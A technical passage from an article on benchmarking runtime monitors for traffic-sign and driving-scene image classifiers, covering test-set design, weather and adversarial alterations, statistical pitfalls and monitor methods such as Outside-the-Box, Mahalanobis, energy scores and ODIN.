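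Merged datasets often share classes, as the German and Belgian sign datasets do. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports that in some widely used out-of-distribution sets, more than half the images show objects from the known classes. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 supposedly new images show a known class, and the classifier labels them correctly. If a monitor rightly accepts them, they count as 1,000 missed detections, so even a perfect monitor can't score above 90%. Testers should compare the two class lists by hand and then look through a sample of the images, because a photograph of a new class may have a car in the background.

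*Decodable but Not Detectable* found a benchmark that labelled some classes as unknown but left their training images in the normal examples used to fit the detector. The detector learned that these classes were normal, which inverted its scores. Anyone who holds out a class has to remove it from both the classifier's training data and the monitor's fitting data.

The choice of new classes can matter more than the choice of monitor. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) compared 21 detectors on 14 out-of-distribution sets for ImageNet classifiers. It set each detector's threshold to classify 95% of one kind of image correctly and measured the error rate on the other kind. The best detector had an error rate of 1.2% on a set of plant photographs and 65.0% on the Fi-ImageNet-1k set, whose images come from ImageNet's validation set. On three sets from which researchers had removed known classes, the lowest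 error rates were between 12.2% and 18.8%. Tests of a traffic-sign monitor should therefore include foreign signs and advertising boards as well as unrelated images, such as pictures of frogs.

### Weather, noise and sensor defects

A fault template is the rule that produces a threat. It should specify the operation, its strength and the random seed so that another tester can reproduce the images.

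Fog shows why the operation matters. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes fog filters, which general robustness benchmarks apply to an image, from physical models that use the depth and geometry of the scene. In the standard physical model, a point of brightness *J* at distance *d* appears with brightness

*I* = *J*·*t* + *A*(1 − *t*), where *t* = *e*^(−*βd*).

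*A* is the brightness of the fog, and *β* is its density. With *β* = 0.02 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 150 metres, *t* is 0.55 at 30 metres and 0.14 at 100 metres. The contrast between the black digits and white disc of a speed limit sign falls from 255 grey levels to 140 at 30 metres, and to 35 at 100 metres. A filter that fogs the whole picture evenly does not reproduce this effect of distance. This matters less for a cropped picture of a sign, because the whole face of the sign is at one distance, but the background will still look too clear.

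Artificial weather can also be a poor guide to how models behave in real weather. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) examined models that label street scenes, comparing how artificial changes affected them with how real conditions did in ACDC, a set of driving photographs. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, even though the artificial snow looked wrong to a human observer. It was only 0.270 for night, which the artificial version imitated by changing the brightness. Real night pictures also contain headlights, glare and sensor noise. Artificial fog was a poor substitute for real fog too.

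These correlations are for the models, not their monitors. A monitor that examines the image could learn to recognise the texture of artificial snow, score well in the benchmark and miss real snow. Testers who use artificial weather should include at least a small set of photographs of real weather and check that the monitor gives similar results on both.

Real photographs can also be used to set the strength of artificial weather. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, selected two measurable image features that distinguish real rain from clear weather, and two that distinguish snow. It required these features, at every strength of artificial weather, to fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images. This excludes weather far heavier than the real photographs show, though matching a few measurements doesn't guarantee that models will respond to artificial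 weather as they do to real weather.

Noise and sensor defects are simpler to produce, but the alteration should match how the fault occurs. A stuck pixel stays in the same place from frame to frame, so a script that picks new pixels for every image produces noise instead. For real defects, testers can use *S2R-Bench* (2025), which contains sensor anomalies recorded on the road under various weather and lighting conditions.

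Strong alterations can invalidate the label. Testers can leave out unreadable images instead of requiring an alarm on them. Mishra and colleagues excluded signs below a minimum visibility so that the detector would not lose points for them. Geometric changes need a separate check because they can make the label wrong even when the image is clear. Mirroring turns a "keep right" sign into a "keep left" sign, and a large enough rotation can turn an arrow that points left into one that points ahead.

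### Adversarial changes

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a common way to make adversarial images. It calculates how the classifier's error would change if each pixel became slightly brighter, then moves every pixel by a small amount in the direction that increases the error:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*)).

Here *x* is the image, *y* its true label, *f* the classifier and *L* a measure of the classifier's error. If *ε* is 4 grey levels, each colour value rises or falls by 4, which people barely notice.

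Because the formula contains *f*, the images are specific to one classifier. If engineers retrain or replace it, the old images may no longer cause errors, and testers have to generate them again. A benchmark that distributes ready-made adversarial images tests whether an attack on one network also works on another. This test is legitimate but easier for the system, so the data profile should record whether its images were generated for the classifier under test or for a different one.

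Testers should also record how often the attack succeeds, because the monitor has no error to catch on images where the attack fails. Sahu and Carlan tried to make a classifier mistake other images for stop signs using a repeated version of FGSM, which worked on 25.8% of those images. They add that testers should check whether an artificial attack could occur in the operational design domain. An attacker needs access to the digital image to use FGSM, but not to put false lane markings on a road.

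### Severities and proportions

Alterations are most informative at strengths where the classifier is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial snow to the German traffic signs, the share of stop signs that the classifier missed rose from 3.3% to 32.6%. This is a useful test because the monitor has to separate the misses from the correct readings. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 reduced their railway model's overlap score from 57.9% to below 5%, and when nearly every output is wrong, a monitor that always raises an alarm looks almost perfect.

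The proportion of altered images is a compromise between matching operating conditions and including enough rare threats to measure the monitor precisely. Arlat and colleagues recommended sampling faults from what the system will meet in operation, but most threats are rare. If fog occurs in 2% of driving, a random sample of 10,000 images contains about 200 foggy ones. A classifier that misreads 30% of them makes 60 errors, and if the monitor catches half of these, the standard error of its estimated detection rate is about 6.5 percentage points. With 2,000 foggy images, there would be about 600 errors, and the standard error would fall to about 2 points.

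Testers can include each threat more often than the vehicle would meet it, report the results for each threat separately, and then weight them by how common the threat is. Suppose a monitor raises needless alarms on 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. If half the test set is foggy, it raises needless alarms on 10.5% of all images. If fog occurs in 2% of driving, the rate is 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 20%, or about 1.4%. Only the second figure reflects the monitor's availability on the road. The share of classifier errors in the test set also affects the monitor's precision.

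Sahu and Carlan's method searches for difficult images by keeping new test images that lower the classifier's performance. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the error rate on images chosen for their difficulty can't be used to estimate the error rate in traffic, so these images need a separate group.

To let readers repeat such calculations, testers should publish four counts for each threat and strength: the number of images, the number of separate signs or drives they come from, the number of images the classifier misread, and the number the testers discarded as unreadable. Two older benchmarks show what happens when some of these counts are missing.

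### The 79 test sets of Ferreira and colleagues

Ferreira and colleagues built their 2021 benchmark from three public datasets. GTSRB has 43 classes, with 39,200 images for training and 12,600 for testing. BTSC, the Belgian traffic sign dataset, has 62 classes and 7,000 images in total. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes of animals and vehicles, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing.

Three of the test sets contain new classes. The first uses German signs as normal data and Belgian signs, which look similar, as new classes. The second pairs German signs with CIFAR-10, which looks very different. The third reverses the second, with CIFAR-10 as normal data and German signs as new classes, so the classifier and monitor come from different training data than in the second.

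The other sets contain altered copies of the GTSRB or CIFAR-10 images. Ferreira and colleagues applied 19 transformations, including snow, fog and rotation, at two strengths on a scale from 1 to 5, and used FGSM for the adversarial images. Nineteen transformations at two strengths on two datasets make 76 sets, and the three new-class sets bring the total to 79. This total includes the adversarial sets only if FGSM is one of the 19 transformations.

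Each test set combines normal images with one type of threat. For the altered sets, the researchers held out 20% of the normal data from the classifier's training and combined it with an altered copy of the entire original dataset. This would make one-sixth of the images normal and five-sixths altered, although some of the published scores imply a different mix. Conditions such as fog are much less common than this on most roads, so the overall rates from these sets need reweighting before they can be applied to driving.

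Altering the entire dataset also means that the altered images include copies of pictures the classifier saw in training, while the normal test images are new to it. The two groups therefore differ not only in fog or snow but also in whether the classifier has seen the pictures before. The classifier may be more accurate on foggy copies of training pictures than on foggy pictures of signs it has never seen, which would leave the monitor with too few errors to catch. Altering only the held-out images would have avoided this.

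New classes make up only three of the 79 sets, so they contribute only 4% of an average over all the sets. The 19 transformations also may not be independent tests. *CrowdCC* found that models ranked almost identically under lens flare and haze, with a correlation of 0.944. It kept both because they arise at different stages of image capture and need different remedies. These differences justify reporting the two results separately, but the high correlation means they shouldn't be counted as independent evidence.

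### The six test cases of Henriksson and colleagues

Two years earlier, Henriksson and colleagues had proposed a fixed set of six test cases so that researchers could compare monitors on the same data. They call normal images "inliers" and the rest "outliers".

| Normal data | Outliers | Training images | Normal test images | Outlier images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | Omniglot, characters from over 50 alphabets | 60,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
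| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, 200 classes | 50,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Simulated sunny highway | The same highway in fog | 7,629 | 788 | 787 |
| Simulated sunny highway | Simulated city streets | 7,629 | 788 | 488 |
| Real daytime driving without rain | Real night driving | 120,000 | 127,500 | 75,000 |
| Real daytime driving without rain | Real driving in rain | 120,000 | 127,500 | 60,000 |

The cases become more realistic down the table. The simulated images come from Pro-SiVIC, a commercial driving simulator that also outputs the correct class of every pixel. The real images come from DR(eye)VE, a collection of 74 five-minute driving videos with data on the light and weather.

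Tiny ImageNet overlaps with CIFAR-10 because both contain animals and vehicles, and Henriksson and colleagues expected this to blur the results. Their monitor based on softmax confidence separated the two datasets with a score of 0.857, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of its apparent mistakes were probably Tiny ImageNet cars and cats that the classifier had recognised.

The simulated cases have the opposite weakness. The foggy images are well designed because they differ from the highway test images only in the added fog. But one of the first monitors, a network trained to model sunny highway images, scored a perfect 1 on both fog and city streets, so these cases can't show whether a later monitor is better. This monitor also ran without a classifier, so the result doesn't show whether it would catch wrong labels. A sign classifier might work just as well in the city as on the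 highway.

Henriksson and colleagues did not run either monitor on the real driving videos. The two video cases are still the most relevant to cars, but they have fewer independent images than the table lists.

### Successive video frames

The four counts for real driving are all multiples of 7,500, which is the number of frames in a five-minute video at 25 frames per second. The 75,000 night images therefore probably come from just ten videos, and the 60,000 rain images from eight. Successive frames are nearly identical, so if the monitor misses an error in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next 20.

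Survey statisticians have a formula for this situation. If *n* images come in groups of *m*, and images in the same group have a correlation of *ρ*, they carry about as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

independent images. With 75,000 frames in groups of 7,500 and a modest correlation of 0.1, the result is 75,000/750.9, or about 100. An error bar that treated the frames as independent would be 27 times too narrow. Adding frames from the same ten drives would hardly help, whereas ten more drives would double the information.

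Two frames from the same rainy evening are not independent, even if testers keep only one frame per sign or one every few seconds. Resampling whole drives is therefore a safer way to calculate uncertainty. With a set of ten drives, the test software draws ten at random, allowing repeats, computes the monitor's score on them, and does this a thousand times. The spread of the scores shows how much the result depends on which drives were in the set.

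The order of the frames matters too. Ferreira and colleagues presented their images in random order, as is usual with collections of single photographs. This works for a monitor that checks each image separately, but any system that uses past frames, as the Indian traffic sign system does before it accepts a label, needs unbroken sequences.

### Measuring the distance from the training data

A benchmark can report how far each test set lies from the training data. SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, provides several measures. Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, in *SafeML*, start from the cumulative distribution of each feature. If the feature is brightness, *F*(*x*) is the share of images with a brightness of *x* or less. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance is the largest gap between the curves of the two datasets,

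*D* = max |*F*_train(*x*) − *F*_test(*x*)|,

and the Wasserstein distance is the area between them,

*W* = ∫ |*F*_train(*x*) − *F*_test(*x*)| d*x*.

Suppose the brightness of the training images follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 30 grey levels, and fog makes every image 20 levels brighter. Then *W* is 20 and *D* is 0.26. If the fog added 200 levels instead (ignoring the upper limit on brightness), *W* would rise to 200, while *D* could not exceed 1. *W* is therefore better for comparing strong alterations, and *D* for comparing features with different units.

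SafeML monitors a classifier by collecting images, grouping them by predicted class and comparing each group with the training images of that class. In 2021, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues applied this method to GTSRB in *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*. They turned each 30 × 30 picture into three lists of 900 values, one per colour, and compared the distributions pixel by pixel. They kept only the differences that were statistically significant in a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data. Their classifier correctly read 435 of 450 signs with a 60 km/h limit. When they compared the 15 misread signs with the training images, the differences were largest in the middle of the picture, where the digits are.

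This shows that misread signs differ from the training images once someone has separated them from the rest. On the road, they would arrive mixed with the other signs, and 15 misread signs in 450 would barely change the distribution.

In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) used a power analysis to estimate how many images SafeML needs. A power analysis estimates the sample size needed to detect a difference of a given size. Using data from a driving simulator, they calculated a minimum of 91 images and added a margin to reach about 120, or four seconds of video at 30 frames per second. But such calculations normally assume independent samples, and 120 successive frames show one short stretch of road. Their evaluation was also generous, because it compared batches with at least 80% correct predictions with batches in which every prediction was wrong.

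In a second experiment, on GTSRB, their classifier reached 99.73% accuracy and made too few errors to study. They therefore left one class out of its training, which lowered the accuracy to 97.5%. About nine in ten of the errors then came from the missing class, so the clear separation they found mostly concerns new classes and is weak evidence about ordinary misclassifications.

A small distance doesn't prove that the test images are like the training images, because SafeML measures the distance one feature at a time. In pictures made by taking each pixel from a different, randomly chosen training image, every pixel would have the right distribution and the distances would be close to zero, but the pictures would be meaningless. A milder example in the original *SafeML* experiments is the XOR dataset, where one class occupies two opposite corners of a square and the other class the remaining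 two, so the classes look much the same along either axis. A classifier that can only draw a straight line had an accuracy as low as 51% on this data, while the accuracy estimates based on SafeML's distances ranged from 76% to 99%.

Other measures can compare whole images. *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses the maximum mean discrepancy. This measure compares the datasets' average positions in a space of many combined features and can detect the scrambled pictures. In the same paper, a detector trained on daytime images from BDD100K, a large driving dataset, performed much worse at night.

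A large distance doesn't prove that the classifier will fail, either, since some classifiers are robust to certain shifts, as Aslansefat and colleagues acknowledge. The distance also doesn't always reflect a change in conditions. In *Case study on the use of the SafeML approach*, Bergler, Tavakoli Kolagari and Lundqvist cut out objects of 23 classes from nuImages, a set of 93,000 street scenes. They found that classes with lower accuracy tended to lie further from the training data. The outlier was a class of movable barriers, with an accuracy of 76% against an average of 91%. It stood out because it contained several different kinds of barrier, not because its images came from new weather or new places.

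Testers should therefore calculate the distance from the training data to the normal test images as a baseline, and report each threat's distance next to it. If a threat is no further away than the normal images, the alteration may be too weak, or the chosen features may not capture it. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes later versions of SafeML that use values from inside the network instead of pixels. These versions probably suit photographs better, since moving a sign a few pixels changes many pixel values but not what the sign means.

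### Driving datasets from 2025 and 2026

Small-image collections such as CIFAR-10 are still useful for checking that the test software works. Newer datasets are more suitable for judging an automotive monitor, and the choice among them depends on the classifier and the threat.

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) introduced TS-1M in March, a dataset of over a million traffic sign images from around the world. It has 454 standardized categories, compared with 43 in GTSRB. These help with the overlap problem, because a German stop sign and a Belgian one can share a label. A tester could hold out whole categories as new classes and use rare categories to look for errors on known signs. Its benchmark tests only classifiers, so testers have to add the monitor and oracle themselves.

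Mishra and colleagues provide sequence data in four night-time videos from Indian roads, with 62,707 labelled signs in 24,721 frames. They recorded one of the four separately as an out-of-distribution case. Four videos cover very few drives, so they are better for studying how a monitor behaves from frame to frame than for estimating its error rate.

The choice of datasets is widest for classifiers that label every pixel. ACDC dates from before 2025 but remains a standard source of images of real bad weather. It has 4,006 images of fog, night, rain and snow, with matching images of the same places in clear conditions. About 1,000 of them show fog, but nobody measured how dense it was. *FogDrive* (2026) provides simulated driving scenes in graded fog, so a tester can find the density at which a monitor starts to fail. The tester can use FogDrive to plot the monitor's performance against fog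 density, and ACDC to check how realistic that curve is.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) provides a useful test plan. It examines new objects, changed conditions and the two together. For the first two, it uses the Bravo datasets, which add artificial objects, rain or lens flare to images from Cityscapes, a collection of German street scenes. Because the underlying streets stay the same, a monitor can't succeed by recognising a different city. (The paper calls new objects "semantic shifts", a term that Ferreira and colleagues' 2025 survey uses for unfamiliar-looking members of known classes.)

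Some datasets focus on unexpected objects on the road, but the older ones are limited. LostAndFound, for example, covers nine types of object in German streets, according to *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025). That paper introduced ComsAmy, which adds bad weather and more complicated scenes. *ClimaOoD* (2025) criticizes ComsAmy for having only 468 images and offers a larger synthetic set that varies the scene, weather and object. *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)* (2025) provides lidar recordings of real objects that researchers placed on roads, labelled point by point.

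Artificial alterations can't reproduce the threat posed by a change of country. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treats Cityscapes as normal data, the German dataset A2D2 as a minor shift and the Indian Driving Dataset as a major one. The major shift can cause many needless alarms. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) applied methods trained on German streets to Indian video, and all of them reported many nonexistent obstacles, especially at night. That test changed both the country and the obstacles, so separating the two effects also requires Indian scenes with no obstacles.

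None of these datasets covers every threat. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detection under changing conditions, warns that across the large driving datasets KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open, differences in sensors and labelling rules can matter more than differences in how the scenes look. It recommends testing on several kinds of shift instead of a single pair of datasets. For a traffic sign monitor, a reasonable minimum would be held-out categories from TS-1M, artificial fog and sensor defects on held-out images, and real night and rain recordings from the vehicle's own camera. Those recordings are the most expensive part, but no public dataset can replace them because the monitor has to work with that camera.

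## Specifying the classifier, the monitor and the response to an alarm

After choosing the test images, testers need to specify the classifier, the monitor and the response to an alarm, because changing any of these can change the results. A change is easy to miss if the name stays the same, for example when a supplier retrains the classifier or when a researcher rebuilds a monitor from a published description and ends up with a different one.

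### What to fix and record

| Part | What to fix and record |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Architecture, exact weights, image preprocessing, training data, accuracy on each group of test images |
| Monitor | What it reads, its parameters, its fitting images, its alarm threshold, whether a high score means normal or abnormal |
| Response | What the system outputs or does after an alarm, and for how long |
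| Platform | Processor, memory, numerical precision, software libraries and their versions |

Two training runs of the same architecture produce different weights and different errors, so the architecture's name is not enough to identify a classifier. Testers should save the weights file and publish its checksum, a short code that changes if the file changes. They should also test the version that will run in the vehicle, because engineers often round a network's weights to make it run faster on a small computer, and rounding shifts the internal values that many monitors use.

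Preprocessing can also change how a monitor behaves. The monitor ODIN, for example, shifts every pixel by a tiny amount, such as 0.0014, before it computes a score. This shift is about a third of a grey level if pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it has practically no effect if they run from 0 to 255.

In their 2025 survey, Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by whether they read the classifier's input, internal values or output. A monitor that reads only the input works with any classifier, including one a supplier delivers as a sealed product, but it has no information about which images are difficult for that classifier. Internal values carry this information, but the developer has to choose which layer of the network to read, and the survey found no settled guidance on that choice. Output values are the easiest to use but the least detailed.

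Some networks learn to classify inputs and to reject them at the same time. Changing the rejection rule means retraining the classifier, so testers cannot compare such a monitor with others on an identical classifier, though they can still compare the complete systems.

The record should state whether a high score means that an image looks normal or abnormal, because this varies between methods. High softmax confidence means that it looks normal, while a large distance from the training data means that it looks abnormal. If a tester gets the sign wrong, a monitor that should get 0.9 for separating errors from correct predictions will appear to get 0.1.

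### The test loop and its readouts

In the 2021 benchmark, Ferreira and colleagues sent images through the system one at a time. The classifier predicted a label, the monitor checked it, and any alarm cancelled the prediction. The loop below follows the same order and adds timing.

```
load the classifier, monitor, threshold and response
process a few hundred images without recording them

for each image x in the test set:
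    t0 = clock()
    prediction, raw_scores, internal_values = classifier(x)
    t1 = clock()
    score = monitor(x, internal_values, raw_scores, prediction)
    alarm = (score > threshold)
    t2 = clock()
    if alarm:  output = response(prediction)
    else:      output = prediction
    save one readout for x

after the loop:
    add the true labels and apply the oracle
```

The true labels stay in a separate file until the loop ends. For the foggy 30 sign that the classifier read as 80, a readout might look like this:

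| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Image and physical sign | 01734-fog, sign 0058 |
| Threat and strength | Fog, level 2 of 3 |
| Prediction and confidence | Speed limit 80, 0.89 |
| Raw scores | 43 numbers |
| Internal values | 128 numbers from the last hidden layer |
| Monitor score and threshold | 0.72 and 0.60 |
| Alarm | Yes |
| System output | No label, current limit kept |
| Classifier time and monitor time | 4 ms and 6 ms |
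| Peak memory | 212 MB |
| Versions | Checksums of classifier and monitor |
| True label, added afterwards | Speed limit 30 |

Saving the raw scores and internal values takes little storage. For the 12,600 test images of the German traffic sign dataset, 43 raw scores at four bytes each take up 2.2 MB, and 128 internal values take up 6.5 MB. With these files, a tester can later test several other monitors without running the classifier again, except monitors that need the image itself or a second pass through the network.

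### Reconstructing the input image

One way to check an input is to train a network to redraw normal images and test whether it can redraw the new one. *Adversarially Learned One-Class Classifier for Novelty Detection* (Sabokrou, Khalooei and colleagues, 2018) trains two networks together on images of a single normal class. A reconstructor *R* receives an image *X* with added noise and learns to restore the clean version. A discriminator *D* learns to tell real images from restored ones, while *R* learns to produce images that *D* classifies as real. Training also penalises *R* for the squared difference between the original and the restored image, ‖*X* − *R*(*X*)‖². After training, *R* restores images of the normal class well and distorts others.

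At runtime, Sabokrou and colleagues pass the image through *R*, give the result to *D*, and treat the image as abnormal if *D*(*R*(*X*)) is at or below a threshold. On one set of object photographs, with a single normal class, redrawing the image with *R* first gave a separation score of 0.942, compared with 0.932 when *D* received the image directly.

The 2021 benchmark includes this method as ALOOC (usually ALOCC), but Ferreira and colleagues describe a different decision rule. Their version raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds the class average from training, a limit that many normal images will also exceed. Sabokrou and colleagues considered reconstruction error but decided not to use it for detection. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) also describes detection with the discriminator. The benchmark's results for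 ALOOC are therefore weak evidence about the original monitor.

The method also needs one model per class, or 43 models for the German signs. It doesn't examine the classifier, so it is unlikely to catch an error on an ordinary image. For example, it can easily reconstruct a clear 30 sign even if the classifier misreads the sign as 80.

### Boxes and distances inside the network

In *Outside the Box*, Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) run the training images through the trained classifier, keep those it labels correctly, and group them by class. For each class, they store the lowest and highest value of every neuron in a chosen layer. These ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

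The paper's example has a layer with two neurons. Five training images of one class produce the pairs (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box for this class runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second. Suppose the classifier assigns a new image to this class. If the image produces (0.03, 0.35), the pair lies inside the box and the monitor accepts the label. If it produces (0.03, 0.45), the pair lies outside the box and the monitor raises an alarm.

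A single box can cover a lot of empty space when the images of a class form several groups. Henzinger and colleagues therefore use a clustering algorithm to find the groups and draw a box around each. They can also enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms. Enlarging the example box by 10% around its centre widens the second range to 0.264–0.396, so an image with a value of 0.395 would now pass.

The monitor normally outputs only a yes or a no, but testers can turn that output into a score by computing how much a box would have to grow to include the image. They can then compare the monitor with others at several alarm thresholds. They should never test it on the images used to fit it, because by construction it accepts all of them.

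Here, too, the 2021 benchmark appears to have used a different monitor. Ferreira and colleagues describe a two-dimensional box and compare three ways of reducing the internal values to two dimensions. Henzinger and colleagues keep a range for every neuron and use two dimensions only to draw their figures. An image can fall inside two of a layer's 128 ranges but outside others, so a monitor that checks only two of the original ranges can miss images that the full version would reject.

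The Mahalanobis monitor measures a distance instead of drawing a boundary. As *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) sets out, the developer computes the mean *μ_c* of the internal values for each class *c*, and one covariance matrix *Σ* that describes how the values vary together. For a new image with internal values *h*(*x*), the distance is

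*M*(*x*) = min over *c* of (*h*(*x*) − *μ_c*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − *μ_c*).

The matrix gives less weight to neurons whose activations vary more. If two uncorrelated neurons have standard deviations of 1 and 3, a deviation of 3 units from the class mean adds 9 to the squared distance for the first neuron but only 1 for the second.

The full method also changes the image slightly to move it towards the nearest class, and combines the distances from several layers using logistic regression. Fitting the regression requires abnormal images as well as normal ones, so the record should state which abnormal images the developer used. Guérin and colleagues used only the last layer before the classification.

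The Mahalanobis formula uses the nearest class, whereas Outside-the-Box checks the class that the classifier predicted. Suppose a classifier labels a 30 sign as an 80 sign, but the values in an earlier layer are still typical of a 30 sign. The Mahalanobis distance is small because the values are close to the class of 30 signs, so the monitor accepts the wrong label. Outside-the-Box would compare the same values with the box for 80 signs and could raise an alarm. This may help explain why Outside-the-Box had the highest recall for errors in the comparison by Guérin and colleagues.

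### Fitting only on correctly classified images

A few misclassified training images can make a box much too large. In the two-neuron example, if one such image had the values (0.45, 0.30), including it would widen the first range from 0.04 to 0.45. The monitor would then accept every later image that fell into the added space.

When Guérin and colleagues left such images out, mean recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, so the monitor caught 20 more errors in every 1,000, while precision fell slightly. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gave *p*-values of 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ for the change in recall and 1.6 × 10⁻³ for the change in precision.

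Such small *p*-values show that the gain was consistent, not that it was large. Recall varied far more between scenarios, with a standard deviation of about 0.18. Guérin and colleagues also used a single box per class. With clustering, a stray image might end up in its own small box and do less harm.

The change needs no extra data, since the developer already has the labels and predictions. Henzinger and colleagues included it in their original algorithm and noted that it reduced missed detections. A benchmark that fits the monitor on all training images therefore tests a slightly weaker version than the published one. Guérin and colleagues expect the same step to help when developers choose alarm thresholds for other monitors, but did not test this.

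### Scores computed from the outputs

The simplest output-based monitor uses the highest softmax probability, which *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* tested both on classifier errors and on out-of-distribution images. If *f_j* is the raw score for class *j*, the confidence is

*S*(*x*; *T*) = max over *i* of *e*^(*f_i*/*T*) / Σ_*j* *e*^(*f_j*/*T*),

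with the temperature *T* set to 1. The monitor raises an alarm when the confidence is too low.

Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. If every score falls by the same amount, the confidence stays the same. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use a score that keeps this lost information:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ_*j* *e*^(*f_j*/*T*).

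Training lowers the energy of normal images, so a high energy suggests an unfamiliar image. In one example, a familiar photograph and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

A classifier with three classes is small enough that its scores can be compared by hand. The raw scores below are for speed limits of 30, 50 and 80.

| Image | Raw scores | Softmax, *T* = 1 | Softmax, *T* = 1,000 | Negative energy, *T* = 1 |
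|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear 30 sign | 11, 5, 3 | 0.997 | 0.3349 | 11.00 |
| Advertising board | 7, 1, −1 | 0.997 | 0.3349 | 7.00 |
| Blurred sign | 11, 10.5, 3 | 0.622 | 0.3343 | 11.47 |

For the clear sign, the softmax value is 1/(1 + *e*⁻⁶ + *e*⁻⁸) = 0.997, and the negative energy is 11 plus the logarithm of the same denominator, or 11.00. The board's scores are all 4 points lower, so its softmax value is the same and only its energy differs. For the blurred sign, the classifier scores 30 and 50 almost equally, so an error is likely, and the softmax value is lower. But the second high score adds to the sum used to calculate the energy, so by that measure the blurred sign looks more normal than the clear one.

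A monitor should be tested on the errors it is supposed to catch. Liu and colleagues tested their energy score on out-of-distribution images. When they set the threshold to accept 95% of normal images, the energy score also accepted 33% of the out-of-distribution images, averaged over six datasets, compared with 51% for softmax. Fine-tuning the classifier with additional outlier images reduced the energy score's rate to 3.3%. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so testers have to treat the result as a new classifier and measure its accuracy again.

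ODIN combines a high temperature with a small change to the image. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, first compute the softmax confidence with a temperature such as 1,000. They then move every pixel slightly in the direction that increases this confidence,

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇ log *S*(*x*; *T*)),

and run the changed image through the network again. The monitor raises an alarm if *S*(*x*′; *T*) is at or below the threshold. The step resembles the fast gradient sign method, but it makes the prediction more confident instead of making it wrong. It tends to raise the confidence more for normal images than for unfamiliar ones, which widens the gap between them.

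At a temperature of 1,000, all the probabilities are nearly equal. For *N* classes, the confidence is approximately

(1/*N*) · (1 + (*f*_max − *f*_mean)/*T*),

so the score mainly shows how far the top raw score lies above the average. This explains the odd thresholds in the 2021 benchmark. Ferreira and colleagues used 0.0237 for the 43 German sign classes, just above 1/43 = 0.0233, and 0.1007 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10. By the formula, these correspond to a lead over the average of about 19 and 7 points. Testers therefore have to save ODIN's scores and thresholds with enough digits. If somebody rounded 0.0237 to 0.02, the monitor would never raise an alarm, because the highest of 43 probabilities cannot be below 1/43.

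Liang and colleagues tuned the temperature and the pixel change with 1,000 images from each out-of-distribution set, then tested on the rest of that set. As *Generalized ODIN* (2020) points out, this produces a separate setting for every test set. A monitor in a car has only one setting and meets threats nobody has sampled. *Generalized ODIN* chooses the pixel change using only normal images, and Ferreira and colleagues also used only normal images to set their thresholds. Results from the two kinds of tuning are not comparable, although both are called ODIN.

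OpenMax, another output-based method, adds a class for unknown images. According to *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), it computes a centre for each class from correctly classified training images. It then fits a Weibull distribution, which suits extreme values, to the largest distances from that centre. If a new image lies unusually far from the centres of its most likely classes, OpenMax lowers the raw scores of those classes and assigns the difference to the unknown class. After applying softmax to the revised scores, the monitor raises an alarm if the unknown class has the highest probability or if the highest probability is too low.

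### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods combine information that older ones use separately. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses layers before the last one. Shin and Kim's CANARY, like Outside-the-Box, compares an image with its predicted class. It is an obvious candidate for a new benchmark because of its strong results on classifier errors. For the two-score system of Li, Sha and colleagues, the record must include both scores and both thresholds.

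*Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* also points to foundation models, large networks trained on broad collections of data, as a new basis for output-based detection. A monitor built on a separate foundation model would have the same weakness as other monitors that ignore the classifier. It could also be many times larger than the classifier it checks, so the memory measurement matters more.

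Testers should use the highest softmax probability as a monitor on the same classifier, alongside any new methods they choose. Earlier comparisons found few methods that beat it consistently, and it takes almost no computation. The older monitors are still useful for checking the test software against published results.

### One monitor on several classifiers

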